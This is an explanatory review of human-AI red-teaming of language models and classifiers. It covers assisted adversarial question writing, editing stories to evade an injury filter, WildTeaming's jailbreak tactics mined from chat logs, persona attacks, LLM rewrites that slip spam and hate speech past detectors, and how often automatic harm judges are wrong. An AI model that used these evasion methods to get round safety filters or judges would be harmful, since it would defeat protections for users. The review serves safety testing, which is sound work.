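*Learning What to Fail On* describes software that groups the target model's confirmed failures by similarity and learns which groups to use for retraining. After each round of retraining, the software receives a reward that rises with accuracy on difficult validation examples and falls if ordinary accuracy drops or more data is used. This reward measures the usefulness of attacks directly instead of through label accuracy or attack success. RoBERTa's accuracy rose from 75.0 to 81.0 per cent on *Adversarial NLI* and from 54.7 to 72.0 per cent on MultiNLI. The starting scores are hard to interpret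 because MultiNLI is normally much easier than *Adversarial NLI*.

This system may still rely partly on human attacks. It puts similar examples from the training set into the generator's prompt, and when the training set is *Adversarial NLI*, those examples are presumably human attacks. GPT-Red can also take examples of attacks in its prompt, and Wallace and colleagues found that these gave them a high degree of control over its output. They warn that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not generate. If so, a handful of new human attacks could be enough to steer such a generator toward them, whereas T5 needed about a thousand.

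## People and generators working together

In semi-automatic collection, a person and a generator work on the same attack. Their strengths should complement each other, since a language model can write hundreds of questions in seconds but gets many of them wrong, while people are slow to think of new questions but quickly see whether one makes sense.

### An assistant for question writers

*Models in the Loop*, by Bartolo and colleagues, is the largest test of this arrangement. The researchers collected 2,000 validated questions in each of 20 settings and assigned workers at random. Two settings had no assistant, one for ordinary questions and one for adversarial ones. Of the other 18, three used an assistant to collect ordinary questions and 15 used one to collect adversarial questions. BART, a language model, generated the suggested questions, and in six of the 15 adversarial settings the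 software also suggested answers. The target was an ELECTRA model, the strongest on Dynabench at the time, which had already been trained on the questions from *Beat the AI*.

BART produced several questions for each answer, and the researchers compared three ways of choosing which to show first:

- **Likelihood:** the questions BART considered most probable, which tend to be well formed and easy.
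- **Adversarial selection:** the questions for which the target's answer overlapped least with the intended one.
- **Uncertainty:** the questions for which the target was least confident in its answer.

Adversarial selection favours flawed questions, for the same reason that many apparent wins fail validation. In the lighthouse example, if the writer had highlighted 1940, "When did the keeper's daughter leave?" would go to the top of the list because the target would correctly answer 1968. Selection by likelihood would more probably offer "When did Ellen succeed her father?", which is sound but easy. The researchers expected adversarial selection to favour flawed questions and hoped writers would find them better starting points than easy ones.

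The table shows the two settings without an assistant and five of the settings with one. MRQA is a collection of 12 question-answering datasets, and the last column is the average F1 score of a model trained on the 2,000 questions from each setting.

| Help for the writer | Data used to train the assistant | Time per question | Validated model error rate | Time per usable example | MRQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
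| None, ordinary collection | – | 57.2 s | 0.63% | 11,537 s | 52.0 |
| None, adversarial collection | – | 61.5 s | 1.86% | 4,863 s | 58.8 |
| Questions, adversarial selection | SQuAD | 62.6 s | 4.66% | 1,750 s | 55.0 |
| Questions, adversarial selection | *Beat the AI* | 63.9 s | 6.30% | 1,262 s | 56.7 |
| Questions and answers, likelihood | *Beat the AI* | 38.5 s | 5.63% | 988 s | 55.9 |
| Questions and answers, adversarial selection | *Beat the AI* | 44.2 s | 9.46% | 668 s | 55.2 |
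| Questions and answers, likelihood | Both | 45.9 s | 2.90% | 2,196 s | 56.4 |

The paper's summary reports a speed-up of more than 30 per cent and over five times as many model errors, but no single setting achieved both. In ordinary collection, questions chosen by likelihood reduced the time per question from 57.2 to 37.5 seconds but did not raise the error rate. In adversarial collection, writers were fastest, at 38.5 seconds, when the software chose suggestions by likelihood, but the error rate only tripled. The fivefold increase came with adversarial selection, where the best time was 44.2 seconds, a saving of 28 per cent. Both adversarial results depended on suggested answers. With suggested questions alone, the best time in adversarial collection was 53.6 seconds, and adversarial selection made writers slightly slower than they were with no help.

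Even so, a usable example took 11 minutes in the best setting, compared with 81 without help. At $10 an hour, that is $1.86 instead of $13.51, excluding validation.

Human attacks account for only a modest part of this saving. With suggested questions and adversarial selection, an assistant trained on ordinary SQuAD questions reduced the time per usable example from 4,863 to 1,750 seconds. Training it on *Beat the AI* instead reduced the time to 1,262 seconds, which saves another $1.36 per example at the same wage. *Beat the AI* cost about $27,000, so a team that bought such a collection only to train the assistant would need about 20,000 usable examples to recover the cost. Human attacks may help more when the assistant also suggests answers, but the researchers didn't test a SQuAD-only assistant in that setting.

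Adversarial selection was effective even when writers were not trying to fool the target. In ordinary collection with the SQuAD assistant, the target got 4.02 per cent of the questions wrong, more than twice the rate for unaided writers who earned a bonus for fooling it.

### Cheaper examples, but not always better training data

None of the six settings with suggested answers scored above 56.4 on MRQA, compared with 58.8 for unassisted adversarial questions. For the fastest of the six, scores fell on 11 of the 12 datasets but rose from 43.4 to 48.4 on DROP, another adversarial dataset. The fastest setting also did better on the *Beat the AI* test questions, scoring 40.3 on those written against BERT, up from 34.2 without help, and 30.7 on those written against RoBERTa, up from 26.9. The assistant seems to have made the questions more like those it was trained on.

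Mixing in 2,000 ordinary SQuAD questions helped. The best setting with suggested answers then scored 61.0 on MRQA, compared with 60.1 for unassisted adversarial questions. That 0.9-point lead could easily be luck, because it comes from picking the best of 15 assisted settings. The setting with the cheapest usable examples still trailed, at 58.8.

That setting also produced weaker training data than the fastest setting on the questions written against BERT (36.2 compared with 40.3), although the target model had got far more of that setting's questions wrong. Kaushik and colleagues had found something similar without an assistant. A team buying training data should therefore be wary of choosing an assistant by its price per usable example. That price is a much better guide for a test set, where only the confirmed errors count.

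### Rewriting violent stories

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted a filter that would almost never fail. Their classifier read three sentences of a story and a proposed fourth, and had to reject the fourth if it introduced an injury. They attacked the classifier in three ways, retraining it on each batch of attacks before starting the next.

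First, contractors wrote stories by hand and watched the classifier's score. GPT-3 then paraphrased the handwritten stories, changing names and details, and the researchers kept only paraphrases that the classifier accepted as harmless. Finally, contractors rewrote existing stories with a tool that highlighted influential words. Clicking on a word showed plausible replacements from a language model, ranked by how much they lowered the score.

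| Attack | Training examples | Labelled as containing an injury | Time per attack, original classifier | Time per attack, retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 1,492 | 46% | 20 min | 44 min |
| GPT-3 paraphrases | 12,514 | 21% | Not reported | Not reported |
| With the tool | 4,904 | 62% | 13 min | 26 min |

The times come from a smaller experiment after the main collection. The tool cut the time people needed to beat the original classifier by 35 per cent, and the retrained one by 41 per cent. Even with the tool, people took longer to beat the retrained classifier than people without it had taken to beat the original.

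People still had to label the generated paraphrases. Only 21 per cent contained an injury, so finding each one that did took nearly five labels on average. Even so, roughly 690 confirmed handwritten examples yielded about 2,600 more. The paraphrases presumably repeat the original tricks, however, so on their own they might add less than might be expected from their number.

A log of one session shows how the person and the tool divided the work. The story began with a classifier score of 0.67 and a character who expected to search among "over a hundred bodies". Accepting suggested replacements lowered the score to 0.066. The person then added a clause by hand, which raised it to 0.11. More suggestions brought it down to 0.0059, and another manual edit raised it to 0.072. After 23 minutes the score was 0.002. Most of the drop came from the suggestions, while the person kept the story more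 or less readable and made sure the bodies stayed in it.

Contractors often settled for borderline cases, such as a story that implied an earlier death. One of the researchers used the same tool for about an hour and produced a story that the classifier accepted even though it had a character whose "heart exploded" and who "died instantly". An average of 13 or 26 minutes per attack is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes to find the failures that matter most.

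Retraining did not make the classifier noticeably worse on ordinary stories, where it missed two of 2,447 injuries both before and after. Attacks made up only about 11 per cent of the final training data, which may be why Ziegler and colleagues avoided the large losses that Sinha and colleagues saw when they finished training without ordinary examples.

### Letting people select instead of write

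AdaTest leaves even less of the writing to people. Ribeiro and Lundberg (2022), in *Adaptive Testing and Debugging of NLP Models*, designed it as a loop:

1. The user supplies a few test sentences on one topic, with the behaviour they expect from the target. The target may pass all of them.
2. GPT-3 sees about seven of these and writes between 25 and 150 more.
3. The software runs the new sentences through the target and puts the likely failures at the top.
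4. The user looks at the first few, accepts the valid ones and sorts them into subtopics.
5. The accepted sentences go into the next prompt, and the loop repeats.

In one session, the user started from "This is not good", which the target correctly treated as negative. The target gave "I didn't think the pizza was any good" a 28 per cent chance of being positive, a sentence about Thai escargot 60 per cent, and "I didn't think the eggs were very good" 94 per cent. The user only had to recognise that each sentence was still a complaint.

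Ten people with a background in machine learning found about five times as many failures per minute with AdaTest as with CheckList, a tool that fills in templates. The researchers removed invalid tests and near-duplicates before counting. Only one person did worse with AdaTest on any task, and the difference was a single failure.

Another 24 people without technical training tried to find harmless political statements that a toxicity classifier would flag. They first wrote their own statements, on a page that updated the classifier's score at every keystroke. With AdaTest, they then found about ten times as many per minute. Some of the gain was practice, because they always wrote unaided first. Ribeiro and Lundberg estimate that practice could explain a factor of 2.5 at most, which would leave a fourfold improvement.

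These are very large savings compared with the tool in the injury study, but the targets were much easier to fool. A loop that searches around each success will also find many variations on the same mistake, so the number of successes per minute is a poor measure of what a team learns.

A better test is whether the findings help repair the model. One company's engineers had used GPT-3 to generate extra training data for a program that spots tasks in emails. After a five-minute demonstration, two of them spent an hour looking for failures with AdaTest, and one spent about three more hours on repairs. The resulting model scored 77.3 on one new test set and 76.5 on another, compared with 65.6 and 66.0 for the model trained on their earlier GPT-3 data. The engineers had the same language model both times, so the gain probably came from how people selected and retested its output.

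Repairs often created new failures. After training on examples about immigration, one sentiment model began to classify even strongly worded opinions on the subject as neutral. The users found such side effects by running the loop again, which is practical when a round takes minutes but much less so when it takes months.

People played a similar role in building WANLI, an inference dataset from 2022. Software looked for hard patterns in an existing dataset, a language model wrote new items with the same patterns, and people revised and labelled them. This approach needs no seed attacks because the patterns come from ordinary data.

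### Choosing between word swaps

Automatic word-swapping programs are good at finding vulnerable words but often choose bad replacements. *Towards Stronger Adversarial Baselines Through Human-AI Collaboration* (You and Lowd, 2022) describes an interface with four modes that lets a person take over the replacement step. In the first mode, the program does everything and the person only rates the result. In the second, the person works alone and sees only the target model's prediction. The third offers lists of replacements for up to five important words, and the fourth colours the important words and updates the colours after every edit.

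In one film review, a program changed "Blue" in the phrase "Pabst Blue Ribbon beer" to "disconsolate". This fooled the target but made no sense. A person saw which words mattered and wrote "Pabst cheap beer", which also fooled the target. The target had been only 62 per cent sure that the original review was positive, so this was not a hard case.

You and Lowd made 532 examples themselves as a pilot. With their tool's help, they succeeded almost as often as the programs and rated the results as more grammatical and plausible. Without help, they succeeded less often and found the work harder. These ratings are weak evidence because they were judging their own tool and writing. They also rated effort on a five-point scale instead of recording time, so the pilot doesn't show that the tool saves labour. For the planned full study, they expected the assisted tasks to take 90 minutes and the unassisted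 one 60.

### Who should judge the result

The assistants described so far help to produce attacks, but people still do the judging. Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, gave people help with both. They asked 71 students to make a shopping chatbot fail, for example by getting it to recommend a supplement in place of prescribed medicine. Each student worked for 12 minutes without help and 12 minutes with it, and the order varied. One assistant suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report.

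With help, the students' average success rate rose from 4.0 to 14.2 per cent, and their total number of successful attacks rose from 11 to 51. If everyone used the full 12 minutes, each success took about 77 minutes without help and 17 with it, including the time spent on reports. Nearly half the students had no success with or without help.

The help with judging worked less well. The second assistant flagged a failure in 275 of the 310 assisted attempts, but the study counted only 51 as successful attacks. Students entered the same failure type as the assistant in 264 of the 275 cases, so at least 213 of those labels were for attempts not counted as successful. Some of these may have been genuine failures of a kind the student was not aiming for, but several students complained that the assistant flagged harmless replies. Students also submitted 150 of 160 drafted reports unchanged.

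If a person sees the machine's verdict before giving their own, they may do little more than copy it. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to save money on validators. A team could avoid it at almost no cost by hiding the verdict until the person has decided, but Park and colleagues did not test this.

Lee and Kahng (2026), in *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution*, kept people in charge of the judgements by having them give reasons. Sixteen participants wrote instructions for a language model that moderates comments. In the assisted version, the system proposed difficult comments, and the participant marked the model's mistakes and gave a reason for each, either their own or one of two suggestions. The system then wrote three similar comments to test whether the reason applied more generally, and proposed a change to the instructions.

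In sessions of up to ten minutes, participants built test sets averaging 14.2 comments with help and 7.9 without. The model mishandled 51.9 per cent of the comments they added with help, compared with 26.7 per cent of those they thought of alone. In total, they found 93 failures with help and 23 without. With help, the final instructions also matched participants' own judgements better on 20 real comments, with an F1 score of 0.69 compared with 0.56. No second person checked the labels, but none was really needed because each participant was setting the policy and was therefore the authority on it, which is rarely the case for questions with a right answer.

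### Do suggestions narrow what people think of?

A writer who sees a generator's suggestion first may stop looking for their own ideas. If many writers see suggestions from the same generator, a large campaign could end up with many versions of a few attacks.

For individuals, however, most of the evidence suggests that help from a generator increases variety. Ribeiro and Lundberg asked a bilingual speaker to look for English sentences that a translation system would give the wrong gender in Portuguese. Working alone, the speaker combined 15 subjects with 11 predicates, all about relatives and jobs, and found four failures. With AdaTest, the same speaker found 32, covering 30 subjects and 27 predicates, such as a woman in a red dress who is someone's best friend. That is only one person, but the students who attacked the shopping chatbot also tried more kinds of attack with help, an average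 of 3.3 instead of 2.5.

The gain looks smaller for a group. With or without help, the 71 students together tried every kind of attack on the researchers' list at least once. Help mainly led more students to try each kind, raising the number who used a typical one from 10 to 21.5. That would benefit a team of three, but a crowd of hundreds would probably have covered the list anyway. A list drawn up in advance also can't show whether anyone had an idea outside it.

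Variety grows more slowly than the number of examples. In the moderation study, the system's help increased the size of the test sets by 79 per cent but the number of categories they covered by only 18 per cent, from 11.7 to 13.8 out of 24. Some of this gap is deliberate, because the system writes three close variants of each failure. New categories also get harder to cover as a set grows.

There are also direct signs of narrowing. Six students told Park and colleagues that the suggestions had shaped or limited their own attempts, and one began to write prompts in the machine's style. But students may also have learned something useful from the examples. The attacks they wrote themselves succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time in the assisted session, compared with 4.4 per cent in the unassisted one. Twenty-four students said the suggestions had led them to attacks they might not otherwise have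 imagined. One student found them helpful when short of ideas, but much less so when already pursuing one.

Searching near known failures can leave whole areas unexplored. *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023) describes CoDev, a tool that trains a small model on a single concept and uses GPT-3 to look for sentences on which the small model and the main model disagree. The researchers applied CoDev to a model that AdaTest users had repaired until new failures became hard to find, and quickly found about five more kinds of failure for each of six concepts. The AdaTest users had apparently run out of failures only near their starting points.

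*Models in the Loop* has the most data on this question but does not settle it. Bartolo and colleagues treat the model's error rate as an indicator of diversity, but it isn't one, because a writer can keep repeating one successful trick. The lower MRQA scores could mean that the questions were narrower, or that they were just as varied but less like ordinary questions. Writers were free to ignore the assistant and often did. When it suggested only questions, they asked for an average of 0.73 suggestions per question, so at least 27 per cent of the questions began without one. Comparing those with the rest might show how much the assistant influenced the wording, although writers probably asked for help when they were stuck.

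An easy precaution is to have people write unaided first and turn on the suggestions when they run out of ideas. This is slower at first, but the generator won't have influenced the early attacks, and the team can use them as seeds for its later suggestions. It may also help to show people what they have already covered. *Supporting Human-AI Collaboration in Auditing LLMs with LLMs* (2023) describes a version of AdaTest that displays topics as a tree of folders and suggests new topics separately from new tests, so that a user can see an empty branch and move to it.

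The choice of people still matters when a machine does most of the writing. In the toxicity study, participants tested the classifier with political opinions from their own side, then again while pretending to be on the other side. Other people from the relevant side approved the pretended opinions only half as often as the sincere ones. AdaTest could supply as many sentences as participants wanted, but participants were poor judges of what the other side would say.

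## Language models as attack writers and as checkers

A team can also use a general language model to write attacks without training it for the job. The team collects human-written attacks, groups them into strategies, prompts the model to apply those strategies to new topics, filters out the poor results and checks the rest. Writing an attack this way costs a few cents, so most of the expense is in the checking.

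### Mining chat logs for strategies

*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) describes an early large pipeline of this kind. It produces jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a chatbot to answer a request it should refuse. The researchers took attacks from two public logs of chatbot conversations rather than paying people to write them. Some users in those logs had tried to get round the safety rules without being asked to.

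1. The researchers took conversations that a moderation program had flagged and ran the prompts through a lightly protected model. They kept the prompts that drew a harmful reply, according to an automatic classifier, which left 16,854.
2. They read about 200 of these and wrote definitions of 35 tactics.
3. GPT-4 went through all the prompts, marking known tactics and describing new ones. It recorded 105,438 uses of a tactic, about six per prompt.
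4. A clustering program merged tactics with similar definitions, leaving 5,688 groups.
5. Another model received a plain harmful request and a random selection of tactics, and rewrote the request using them.
6. Two small classifiers threw out rewrites that had drifted off topic or were no longer harmful.

The count of 5,688 groups depends on how similar two definitions must be before the program merges them, so it is not a count of separate ideas. In the main test of 159 harmful requests, the successful attacks on each target covered 39 to 61 groups. This was more than the 26 to 30 covered by PAIR, a method in which one model keeps revising a prompt until the target complies.

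Against GPT-4, the mined tactics mostly added variety. The new pipeline found a successful attack for 79.9 per cent of requests, and PAIR for 78.6 per cent. The gap was larger when the researchers asked for several distinct attacks on the same request. Averaged over goals of one to five distinct attacks in 30 tries, the pipeline succeeded 60.1 per cent of the time and PAIR 44.9 per cent.

Filtering with the two classifiers before the attack reduced the average number of queries per success against a weaker model from 3.64 to 2.46. The pipeline eventually succeeded on 95.1 per cent of requests with or without the classifiers.

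The researchers then built a public training set of about 262,000 prompts with model-written replies. About 161,000 of the prompts use the mined tactics, or about 800 for every prompt a researcher read in the second step. Nearly half of these 161,000 are harmless requests written to look like attacks.

These lookalikes were needed to keep the model from refusing harmless requests. A model trained only on the harmful items refused 54.4 per cent of the harmless lookalikes in a test, compared with 1.6 per cent for a model trained on the full mixture. A campaign that pays people only for successful attacks would not collect harmless lookalikes.

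Training on the full mixture cut the success rate of new attacks from the same pipeline from 71.0 to 1.7 per cent. The success rate of a separate set of human-written jailbreaks fell from 66.0 to 14.0 per cent. The second result is the better guide to real use, although these attacks, too, were collected in advance rather than written against the retrained model.

### Starting from a list

Google's *AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) starts from a plan of what the test should cover and uses no human attacks. A language model first writes lists of dangerous or illegal activities, types of text, and regions of the world. Developers can edit the lists and weight the entries. The model then writes prompts that combine an activity with a few randomly drawn text types and regions. It labels each prompt as it goes, so the team can count what the set covers without reading it.

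The demonstration produced 3,269 prompts. A keyword search found a listed region in 41.0 per cent of them, a listed activity in 38.4 per cent and a listed type of text in 14.8 per cent. In the nearly 39,000 red-teaming conversations that Ganguli and colleagues had bought, the figures were 1.6, 3.2 and 0.6 per cent. But nobody had asked those workers to cover regions or types of text, so the difference mainly reflects the fact that they had never seen the list.

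Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of the prompts and judged 92.5 per cent of them good enough to use. They did not report how often the prompts made a model fail, so AART's results concern coverage only.

They also left the lists unedited for the demonstration, so the dangerous activities include circuses, horse racing and landfills, and one of the types of text is a stray sentence of the model's commentary. Five regions account for more than half of all mentions of regions. Someone could have fixed the lists in a few minutes, and the researchers call this review critical in real use. Reviewing the lists is a much better use of a person's time than writing prompts one by one, because one correction to a list affects every prompt built from it.

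### Adding a persona

*PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) varies the supposed attacker. It builds on RainbowPlus, a program that rewrites harmful requests by combining listed kinds of risk with listed styles of attack. The researchers added a description of a person, either an expert attacker or an ordinary user, and had GPT-4o rewrite each request as that person might. They wrote the personas themselves in some versions, and GPT-4o invented personas to suit each request in others. The table gives averages over six target models.

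| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None (RainbowPlus) | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Expert: historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Expert: political strategist | About 21% | 0.553 |
| User: stay-at-home mother | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| User: yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Invented experts look like the best compromise because they raised both scores. Personas that the researchers wrote by hand had both the highest and the lowest success rates. The revisionist's speciality was close to the attack style that already worked best without a persona, so the gain may come from using that style more often.

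The variety score measures how few words the prompts share. A yoga instructor brings a different vocabulary, which raises the score even if the underlying trick is the same. GPT-4o, one of the six targets, also decided which attacks had succeeded, so the success rates depend heavily on one model's judgement.

Deng and colleagues then gave the tool to 11 people who test AI systems for a living. Those who edited the generated prompts more had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). With only 11 people and a fixed amount of time, the negative correlation may only mean that writing personas left less time for attempts. All 11 said the tool gave them ideas they would not have had otherwise. One said that most of the prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group rather than members speaking. Participants in the AdaTest toxicity study had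 the same difficulty when they pretended to hold the other side's opinions, so testers who use a language model still need to recruit people from the group concerned.

### What a prompted attack costs

Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, measured the cost of rewriting spam, hate speech, toxic comments and false news so that a language model no longer detects them. In their fuller method, one call to a model explains the target model's decision, a second plans a change, a third makes it and a fourth checks that the meaning is preserved. The cycle repeats up to eight times. With GPT-4o in every role, this method cost $0.070 per input. A simpler method without the first two calls cost $0.015.

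Those prices are per input, including inputs on which the attack failed. Averaged over the five datasets, the fuller method fooled GPT-4o 67 per cent of the time and the simpler one 60 per cent, so each success cost about 10 cents with the fuller method and 2.5 cents with the simpler one. The fuller method costs $5.50 more per 100 inputs and yields about seven more successes, or roughly 75 cents for each extra one. Running the simpler method on more inputs would be much cheaper, provided the team has more inputs and doesn't need the attack to succeed on particular ones.

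The prices also leave out human validation. When Sultana and colleagues read the output, they found spam messages reduced to fragments, which an automatic checker had still rated as very similar to the originals. Toxic comments had become less aggressive, and some of the false news had gained a fictional setting. Some of the attacks counted as successes may therefore be false successes, as with the toned-down claims in the tweet-editing game.

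Suppose a person paid $10 an hour takes 30 seconds to compare each successful rewrite with its original. Each check then costs 8.3 cents, more than three times the cost of producing a success by the simpler method. If a third of the successes fail the check, each usable example costs about 16 cents. That is still far less than human-written examples cost in earlier campaigns, but about three-quarters of it pays for checking.

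A price per input also leaves out fixed costs. *AgenticRed* (2026) used software to search for better ways to organise an automatic attack. One five-day search cost between $500 and $1,000, nearly all of it for hosting models on rented processors. Calls to GPT-5 came to about $10, so quoting only those would understate the cost at least fiftyfold.

Checking can take most of the budget even when no people are involved. *AutoRISE* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own attack strategies. Two runs cost $115.85 in total, and 54 to 72 per cent of each run's spending went on automatic judges, because three judges scored every sample. Testing the finished attacks on another model cost only $1 to $3.

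A team with an easy target may not need a specially trained attacker. In OpenAI's internal tests, Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 the same software as GPT-Red, the attacker they had trained at great expense, and GPT-5.5 made similar progress on the easy tasks.

### The choice of instructions

No matter how cheap the writing becomes, someone still has to tell the model what to attack and how. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 exercises in which people did the attacking and 190 automated methods. The instructions differed along 13 dimensions, including length, the expertise required and the time allowed. They ranged from a single line to more than 500 words, and some defined harm in detail while others left the definition to the attacker.

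To measure how much this matters, the researchers took the instructions from five real exercises with human attackers. They had a model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and loss of autonomy) and three degrees of precision, which gave 45 versions. An attacking model wrote 100 prompts from each version, refined them with PAIR and used them on five targets. Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced a reply that could be scored. The attacking model, the method and the judge stayed the same.

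| Property of the instructions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Short, medium, long | 18.0%, 14.9%, 19.2% |
| Harm named broadly, more narrowly, precisely | 18.3%, 16.1%, 17.3% |
| With examples, without | 21.7%, 14.4% |
| With definitions of harm, without | 15.1%, 18.7% |

Examples made the largest difference, but the evidence for their effect is weaker than one would expect from 20,812 attacks. The researchers assigned the kind of harm and the precision, but whether the instructions contained examples depended on which of the five exercises they came from. The comparison is therefore between two small groups of exercises that also differed in other ways. A cleaner test would compare the same instructions with and without examples.

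The most precise instructions worked best for psychological harm but worst for physical harm. The drop for physical harm was especially sharp against GLM-5.2, where the success rate fell from 13.9 to 5.3 per cent. Feffer and colleagues suggest that naming a severe physical harm triggers the target's refusals. A team that wrote only precise instructions could therefore overestimate the safety of such a model.

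In the researchers' statistical model, a typical change in the kind of harm multiplied the odds of success by about 1.24, and a typical change of target by 1.31. Both effects are modest, and all the measured factors together explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in results. Still, the choice of instructions mattered nearly as much as the choice of target. The main patterns held when the researchers repeated the work with a leading commercial model as the attacker and as a target.

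Two automated tests of the same system can therefore give different results because two people wrote different instructions. Feffer and colleagues recommend publishing the instructions with the results, or at least describing them if the wording might help an attacker. They also concede that every success rate in the study depends on a single automatic judge.

### How often automatic judges are right

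A judge is a language model that takes a request and a reply and classifies the reply as harmful or harmless. Developers usually validate judges on ordinary replies, where the judges' verdicts agree well with people's. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) instead tested judges on the replies that attacks produce.

The researchers ran five kinds of attack on four open models, using 100 harmful requests. A judge called StrongREJECT screened the replies, and people labelled 6,642 of those it flagged as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired others, after a ten-question quiz, to label the rest. Labellers rated each reply from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. This was a fairly generous definition of success, because a reply could count even if its instructions would not have worked.

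People rated only 1,437 of the flagged replies harmful, or 22 per cent. The other 5,205 were false alarms.

The researchers then tried four other judges on a balanced sample, where guessing would score 50 per cent. Many combinations of judge, attack and target scored close to that. The paper gives two figures for the judges' average accuracy, 53 and 57 per cent. Making a judge stricter or more lenient would not have helped much. For JailJudge, one of the four, the AUC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across the attacks on one target, where 0.5 is chance.

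These figures are for hard cases. The researchers labelled only replies that one judge had already flagged, because labelling thousands of refusals would have used up the budget. This left out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. If judges tend to make the same mistakes, the other judges will look worse on this sample than they would on a random one.

The model judges tend to make the same mistakes. On some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were consistently wrong. When three judges all mislabelled a reply, the fourth was right at most about 30 per cent of the time. A panel of judges is a poor replacement for people because it mainly removes errors that the judges don't share.

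False alarms inflate success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N sends a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes and counts a success if the judge flags any reply. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000, the chance of at least one false alarm is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts, and after 10,000 it is almost certain. The attack would appear to succeed even against a model that never gave a harmful reply. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the lowest afterwards.

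*Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports a similar check of Best-of-N. Researchers labelled 500 of a small model's four million replies, sampling separately from those that two judges had flagged and those they had passed. Only 14 per cent of the replies that the judge Granite flagged were harmful, compared with 79 per cent for the HarmBench judge and 88 per cent of those that both flagged. On the 20 hardest requests, only two of the 97 replies that Granite alone had flagged were harmful.

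HarmBench, the more precise judge, flagged only 30 per cent of the harmful replies that at least one judge caught, while Granite flagged 85 per cent. Both judges also missed three harmful replies in a sample of 96. Three is a small number to extrapolate from, but at that rate they would have missed roughly 120,000 harmful replies among the four million, about four times as many as they caught. A team could therefore use these judges to find out whether a failure exists, but not to measure how often it happens.

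### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

A simple correction is to multiply the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of the replies it flags as harmful that people confirm. If a judge reports success on 80 of 100 requests and its precision is 25 per cent, the corrected rate is 20 per cent. This is a rough estimate because it ignores harmful replies that the judge missed, and a request with several flagged replies has several chances of containing one that is actually harmful.

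The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommend collecting several flagged replies for each request for that reason. If each alarm is right with probability q, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N is right is:

1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

With q at 22 per cent, and if the flags are independent, the chance of at least one real failure is 22 per cent for one flagged reply, 71 per cent for five and 92 per cent for ten. Independence is doubtful, though, because a single error in how the judge interprets the request could make all ten flags wrong.

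People have to label replies to estimate precision, which varies with the attack and the target. Estimating a precision of about 22 per cent to within five percentage points takes around 260 labels. At a minute per label, that is between four and five hours for one combination of attack and target, and nearly 90 hours for all 20 combinations in a study with five attacks and four targets. This is far less work than checking every reply, but it is still the largest human task in such a pipeline.

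The researchers also picked the 41 requests on which the judges did best, which raised average accuracy to 70 per cent. They chose the requests using the same labels, so some of that gain is probably luck. A test restricted to harms that are easy to judge could also miss subtler ones.

### Which judgements a machine can make

Other studies report much better agreement between judges and people. In *IndicSafeEval* (2026), native speakers labelled replies in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi as safe or unsafe, and their kappa with the judge was 0.81 to 0.84. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), kappa was 0.74 for final answers, and the judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, although the sample had only 80 items. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a lower kappa, 0.64, from a much larger sample of 3,000 replies labelled by 18 people. Many of the disagreements concerned borderline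 cases.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in how often attacks succeed. Suppose a judge is right 88 per cent of the time on both harmful and harmless replies. If half of all attacks succeed, 88 per cent of the replies it flags are harmful. If 5 per cent succeed, it flags 4.4 harmful replies and 11.4 harmless ones in every 100, so only 28 per cent of the replies it flags are harmful. A judge validated on a model that is easy to attack may therefore be useless on one that resists most attacks. The same effect concentrates paid writers' mistakes among their apparent successes.

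The most reliable automatic checks don't require a judgement about content. A program can test whether an agent sent a secret key to an outside address, as in GPT-Red's games, or whether a calculation gives the right number. The remaining weakness is that the rule itself can be flawed, as the overlap score was in the 2022 question-answering contest.

Judges also do well when they have something to compare a text with. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), three judges decided whether a source supported a claim, and they agreed with human annotators 80 to 95 per cent of the time. One judge caught all 46 unsupported claims that one annotator had found. In some of the disagreements, the judge was stricter than the annotator about claims that slightly overstated their source. Judges should do similarly well on reading questions whose answers are in the passage,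 provided they see the passage and not just the target's answer.

For fixed categories such as hate speech, automatic labels may be good enough for training. In *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), an automatic judge's labels matched people's on 86.4 per cent of an older collection and 87.6 per cent of 900 new texts. The researchers accepted the errors so that they could label far more data. This is reasonable for training data if the errors are spread fairly evenly, as they may have been in the imitation experiment on inference problems, but not for a test made up of confirmed failures.

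People are still needed to decide whether a rewritten text means the same as the original, and whether an open-ended reply obtained by an attack is really harmful. For some subjects, those people need to be specialists. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* says that human evaluation would have been preferable to the automatic checks it used, but that for the unfamiliar goals in its tests, only someone with expertise in the subject could tell whether a particular reply was harmful.
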